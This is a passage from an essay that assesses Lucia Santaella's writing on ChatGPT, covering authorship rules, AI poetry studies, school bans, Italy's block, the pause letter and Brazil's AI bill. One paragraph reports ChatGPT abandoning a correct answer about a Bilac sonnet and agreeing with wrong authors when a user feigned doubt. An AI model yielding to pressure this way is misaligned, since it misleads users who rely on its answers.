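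The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has rules that go further than Santaella's. Its call for papers allows authors to use AI if they disclose any substantive use, and requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the paper. Authors must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* add that an author must present it in person and be visible on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

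Santaella's rule establishes who signs the paper, and the video is meant to show whether the signers understand it. Someone can honestly accept responsibility for a proof they can't follow, but they can then do little more than take the blame if it is wrong. The test has weaknesses, since reviewers do not have to watch the video, an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and a nervous speaker may understand the proof but explain it badly. STOC's organisers call their policies experiments.

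In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing would make a similar change. The conference banned AI-generated text from papers in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it. AI still cannot be an author there, so both conferences now treat it as something close to Santaella's "ally".

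### Parnassian verse

Santaella is much harder on ChatGPT's poetry. In the February article she calls the merit of its poems paltry and says that at best they resemble the worst Parnassian verse. The Parnassians were nineteenth-century French poets, with many followers in Brazil, who prized strict form and polish. Brazilian modernists such as Oswald de Andrade and Mário de Andrade rebelled against them in the 1920s. Her complaint is therefore that ChatGPT is good at rhyme and stanza, but its poems show no influence of modern poetry.

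Santaella does not quote any of the poems. She does not expect ChatGPT to rival the novelist Clarice Lispector, because writing a novel takes a long time, during which the writer gives things up and draws on lived experience. She holds that creating with words, in the radical sense, remains an exclusively human privilege and mystery.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested poems from ChatGPT 3.5, the generation of model Santaella was judging. They collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT write five in each poet's style. Then 1,634 people each read ten poems, half of them imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people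 rated the poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and on the whole they rated ChatGPT's higher. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from a machine.

This finding counts against the view that readers can feel the difference, but it does little to weaken Santaella's argument. Most of the participants did not read poetry regularly. If they preferred a clear imitation of T. S. Eliot to Eliot himself, they liked the kind of verse she accuses ChatGPT of writing.

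Expert readers are a harder test for Santaella's argument. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of creative writing programmes and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. A group of 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for the quality of the AI text was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the ratio rose to 1.87, in favour of the AI text. The extra training had removed many of the clichés that made the text recognisable as AI writing. The result also matters to the copyright dispute, because copying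 the books improved the imitations even though the imitations themselves were not copies.

In a less formal test described by Santaella and Braga, Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used 66 prompts to generate a draft of more than 40,000 characters, which became a story of about 6,000. He entered it under a pseudonym in a Chinese science fiction competition, where only one of the six judges knew that AI had written it. Three judges voted for it, enough for one of the 18 second prizes. A judge who voted against it said he had recognised it as AI writing, but rejected it because it lacked emotion and literary quality.

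All of these readers judged whether a text was good or convincing. The task in the two experiments was to imitate an existing author, so neither could have revealed a new way of writing. Santaella seems to use "radical creation" to mean a new way of writing, since she measures ChatGPT against poets who changed what a poem could be. Readers' preferences are a poor guide to such creation, because many people disliked the modernists at first. A better sign would be other poets starting to learn from a machine's poem, which could take decades.

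Santaella's claim still has problems. She begins her pages on literature by warning against the Romantic myth of the creator but ends them with a mystery that only the poet's rare talent can handle. She also places the poet's secret in language itself, which she says has its own unconscious. If so, it is hard to see why a system that works inside language, combining and selecting words as she describes, should find none of it. She would do better to drop the mystery and keep what she says about time and lived experience. Her claim would then be about how people write books, and a good page from ChatGPT would not refute it.

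It would also leave room for writers who use ChatGPT as an ally, though their work may become more alike. In her 2024 article, Santaella summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some short-story writers received ideas from a language model. Readers found their stories more creative and better written, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But the stories were also more similar to one another than stories written without help.

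## Banning, adapting and regulating

The verb in Santaella's title, *deter*, can mean to halt or to hold back, and the people who wanted to stop ChatGPT in 2023 also had different aims. Schools, a literary prize and the Italian data protection authority tried to keep generative AI out. Thousands of researchers and executives asked companies to stop training more powerful systems, and legislators began to write limits on what such systems may do. Santaella opposes bans and a halt to research but supports legal limits.

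### Schools after the first panic

Santaella describes the first bans in her education chapter for *ChatGPT e outras inteligências artificiais*, edited by Porto, Santos and Bottentuit Jr. (2024). Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked OpenAI's site immediately, and districts from New York to Queensland did the same. Imperial College London and Cambridge warned students not to cheat with ChatGPT. Santaella finds the panic understandable, because ChatGPT could suddenly do the tasks teachers had always used to judge learning. But the mood soon changed. In 2023 the University of Manchester held three meetings on how students might work creatively with generative AI and what teachers should now assess. New York lifted its ban that May.

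Her best argument against bans is that schools can't enforce them. She cites a test of 14 programs that claim to detect AI writing. On average, they correctly identified 96% of human texts and 74% of ChatGPT's texts, but only 42% of ChatGPT's texts that someone had lightly edited. At those rates, a school that received 100 lightly edited ChatGPT essays and 100 essays written by students would catch 42 of the cheats and wrongly accuse four honest students. The figures are from 2023, and both the detectors and the models have changed since.

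Schools can still control what happens in their classrooms. Since January 2025, a federal law has barred Brazilian pupils from using phones at school, with exceptions for teaching, health and accessibility. The law doesn't cover homework, where ChatGPT threatened the essay's value as an assignment.

In February 2023 Santaella wrote that one could easily conclude that assessment by essay was dead. She also reported the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's view that this might not be a bad thing. An essay tests knowledge and writing skill together, and teachers could redesign written work to give more weight to reasoning. The Brazilian educator Sérgio Freire expected schools to return to supervised exams and avoid group work and homework. He thought it would be smarter, though more work, to grade students on how they had worked with ChatGPT, using their account of the steps that led to the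 text. For example, a student writing about the abolition of slavery in Brazil might show her first question, a wrong date in the answer, how she found the mistake and what she rewrote.

Freire's proposal rewards students for checking, which a finished essay doesn't show. But a student can ask ChatGPT to invent the account as well, and teachers need time to read each one. Citelli (2024), in *Espelhamentos*, estimates that Brazilian schoolteachers spend about 30 hours a week in the classroom and have around 300 students. At ten minutes per account, marking one assignment for all of them would take 50 hours.

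### Does ChatGPT do the thinking?

The Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter feared that students who used ChatGPT would outsource their thinking along with their writing. Santaella quoted her in February 2023 but thought that only people who relied on first impressions would agree. She wrote that those who had got over their panic and played with the system found something close to a collaborator.

Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version that gave hints prepared by teachers and was instructed not to reveal the answers, and a third group had only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. All the students then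 took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them.

Wachter was therefore right about unguided use, at least in this school and subject, and Santaella was right that guidance matters, since it removed almost all of the harm. But the guided students did no better at mathematics than their classmates with books, so the experiment does not support the hope, which Santaella also reports, that generative AI could revitalise education.

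Many Brazilian students are in the riskier position. In *TIC Educação 2024*, a national survey by the research centre Cetic.br, 70% of upper secondary students who use the internet said they had used generative AI for school research. Only 32% had received any guidance about it at school.

### Pedagogical inertia

Santaella calls it "pedagogical inertia" when schools and universities keep their teaching unchanged. In her 2024 chapter, she says the lack of good detectors doesn't excuse it. Institutions at every level had already ignored what the internet did to knowledge, and now they have to catch up quickly. She advises each community to agree on its own ad hoc rules rather than wait for universal rules or bans, and recommends a model policy by Ethan and Lilach Mollick. The policy sets out when students may use AI and how to credit it, and makes them responsible for any errors they copy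 from it. She believes that trust between teachers and students, together with redesigned assessment, works much better than policing.

Ferraro and Coelho object that Brazil would first need excellent teacher training, initial and continuing, and heavy investment to get every student online. They report that Santaella asks in the book how countries with overworked teachers and poorly equipped schools can respond, but doesn't answer. The 2024 chapter has no answer either. Santaella calls the question indispensable but says this is not the moment for it.

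This is the biggest gap in Santaella's advice. A teacher with 300 students may keep setting the old essay because she has no time to design anything else, and it is unfair to call this "inertia". Santaella's partial reply is that ChatGPT is free and works on a phone, so students will use it whether or not their school has computers. The survey supports her, but it also strengthens the case for training teachers, because most of these students lack guidance.

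### A prize and a country

In November 2023 the organisers of the Jabuti, Brazil's best-known literary prize, disqualified an edition of *Frankenstein* that had been a semi-finalist for its illustrations, because Vicente Pessôa had used Midjourney to make them. Their rules did not mention AI. When Ormaneze asked Santaella about the case, both mistakenly spoke of a prize for a cover, and she said the organisers had taken it back.

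Santaella replied that banning is foolish and an easy way out. In her view, contests should prepare their judges for new ways of creating and be among the first to notice them. She expected both the outrage and the naive applause to fade as contests wrote rules, and noted that some already existed for work made in partnership with AI.

Santaella is right that the Jabuti needed a rule before the judging began, but that rule could reasonably have excluded AI. Excluding AI from a contest doesn't mean opposing it, just as marathon organisers who don't allow bicycles aren't against cycling. Some contests can be for people who work with AI and others for people who draw without it.

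Italy went much further. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after publishing more information about how it used data, giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check.

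*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compares the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries during the block. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to bypass internet restrictions. The block disrupted some work and did not keep everyone from using ChatGPT, but it won concessions from OpenAI in four weeks. Santaella's word "foolish" fits a ban that is meant to last, but a regulator may need the power to impose a short one.

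### Peirce and the pause

Ormaneze also asked about scientists who wanted to slow AI research down. Santaella answered with Peirce's maxim, "Do not block the way of inquiry", and said that regulation should balance research instead of stopping it. She said the scientists' appeals express the unconscious guilt of developers who have enriched themselves through Silicon Valley's business model or, if the guilt isn't unconscious, are pure theatre. She granted that the appeals might serve as warnings, but said that they did not point to solutions.

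Santaella interprets Peirce's maxim too broadly. He listed four ways of blocking inquiry, all claims that close a question, such as that something can never be known or that a law has reached its final form. A safety limit on an experiment is not such a claim. Santaella comes closer to making one when she calls poetic creation an exclusively human mystery.

The maxim can be stretched to cover a ban on experiments, since a ban also keeps people from finding things out. Stretching it to cover commercial release is much harder, because researchers can go on studying a chatbot while a regulator delays its launch. Training a new model is a more difficult case because it is both research and product development.

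The best-known appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories argued that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and they wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. The letter stated that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general, and it proposed new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Santaella didn't name a particular letter, but her complaint that such appeals offer no solutions does not apply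 to this one.

Her suspicion has some basis, since Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. But the signatories also included university researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and even a bad motive would not make the argument false. If a chemist who got rich from a pesticide says it is poisoning a river, he may feel guilty or want attention, but we would still have to test the water to find out whether he is right. Santaella and Kaufman make a similar mistake when they answer critics of AI by pointing to wounded pride.

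Citelli, a professor of communication at the University of São Paulo, is just as ironic about anxious developers who help build a machine and then offer to save humanity from it. He also reports a better objection from critics such as Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the letter treated AI as an independent being and so drew attention away from the companies that controlled it. This is a good criticism of the letter's emphasis, but it does not show that a pause would have been a mistake.

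No leading laboratory announced a six-month pause in response. By late 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had brought the idea to the US Congress in a bill. The bill had not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

### Genetic engineering and situated ethics

Santaella proposes regulation, which she considers inseparable from ethics because it is rooted in protecting fundamental rights. Her usual example is genetic engineering, and she asks what that field could do without an ethics to regulate it.

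Genetic engineering is a good example, but it supports the pause more than Santaella notices. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most complied, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which nearly all of the work could resume. The biologists who asked for the halt did this kind of research themselves, and the halt led to the kind of regulation she admires. AI would be harder to pause, since far more money depends on it and companies do most of the leading work. Regulation can also include permanent bans. Brazil's 2005 biosafety law, for example, prohibits human cloning and the genetic engineering of human embryos.

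Santaella adds that general principles such as privacy and transparency are not enough. She wants a "situated ethics" that takes account of political differences between countries, and she wants students to learn it at every level, above all on the courses that train developers. Santaella (2025) further explains in *Inteligência artificial* that AI behaves differently in education, health, law and banking, so each field needs to work out its own benefits, side effects and norms. She also says commentators should avoid pronouncing on fields they don't know.

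Santaella has a point. If a student asks ChatGPT to summarise a chapter and it leaves something out, for example, the student may lose a mark. If a doctor asks it to summarise a patient's record, an omission could lead to the wrong treatment, and uploading the record may have broken confidentiality. A single rule about summaries would be too strict for the student or too lax for the doctor. But both may be using the same model, and neither a school nor a hospital can find out what data the company trained it on, so rules for each field need a general law behind them.

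### Brazil's bill

Brazil has been trying to write such a law since 2023. Bill 2338/2023 passed the Senate on 10 December 2024, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The bill sorts AI systems by their risk to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets rules for each level. According to Vilela, it would prohibit systems of "excessive" risk, including weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Senate's text would also make companies pay copyright holders for works they use in training.

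When Santaella spoke to Ormaneze in 2024, a temporary Senate committee was still working on the bill, and she took this as a sign that Brazil was moving in the right direction. The bill has moved slowly since then. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote in June 2026 because the deputies were still drafting their text and wanted to talk to the Senate first. A month later, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies would meanwhile have no general AI law to follow but would have to obey the electoral court's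 strict rules for the campaign. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The electoral rules are a small success for situated ethics, since a body that knew its field acted before Congress did. Congress's delay is a problem for anyone who relies on regulation as the alternative to a ban. ChatGPT became a mass product within months, while the bill had been in Congress for more than three years.

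### Suspicion and care

Until there is a law, much depends on users. Silva reports that Santaella's book recommends an "art of suspicion" and an "art of care" (p. 21), because what AI does also depends on how people use it. The same technology has improved film dubbing and produced deepfakes (forged images or videos). In the 2024 chapter, care means protecting the values behind education while teaching methods change.

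Suspicion of ChatGPT's answers is useful only if the user then checks another source. Citelli asked ChatGPT who wrote a famous sonnet by the Brazilian poet Olavo Bilac, and it answered correctly. When he pretended to doubt this, it apologised and named Manuel Bandeira. When he doubted that too and suggested Gonçalves Dias, it agreed. A suspicious user who did not already know the answer would have exchanged a correct answer for a wrong one.

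Careful use also does not protect people who never used the system, such as a woman whose face appears in a deepfake made by someone else. Santaella partly allows for this, since she also wants ethical rules for the sources, design and certification of such systems.

### Is the answer yes?

Silva's quick answer to the title is "yes", because large states are moving towards regulating and restraining AI. Santaella's later statements sound like "no". In the 2024 chapter she writes that there is no way to avoid what she calls the invasion of GPT, and in 2025 she concluded again that generative AI is here to stay. The two answers are compatible if Silva means that the technology can be restrained and Santaella means that it can't be kept out. But Silva's confidence in large states looks less justified now than in 2023. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set AI regulation aside when they met in September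 2026, according to Senado Notícias.

Santaella argues that AI will stay because no technology of language has vanished since the invention of photography and the phonograph, except those, such as the telegraph and the fax, that were replaced by better ones with the same function. This is a fair reason to expect people to keep using machines that write, but we can't infer from it which companies will own them or on what terms.

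Those terms are Citelli's main concern. In *GPT-3*, Citelli (2023) asks whether treating AI as a natural part of life means giving in to domination by the big technology companies. He quotes the American critic Jonathan Crary, who blames part of the present crisis on people's indifferent acceptance that a few corporations are inventing their future. In his 2024 article, Citelli describes an industry in the hands of a few firms and asks how much of the global South can take part in it.

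Santaella shares some of this worry. She ends the book with a warning about the companies that own AI, and in February 2023 she called the competition between them brutal. Most of her practical advice, though, is for teachers, prize judges and users, who can decide how to work with ChatGPT but have no say in what it costs, what data it collects or when OpenAI changes it. Citelli offers no detailed remedy either, beyond teaching students to analyse such systems critically. His question is still a useful check on the word "inevitable", because companies that sell AI benefit when people believe they have no choice.
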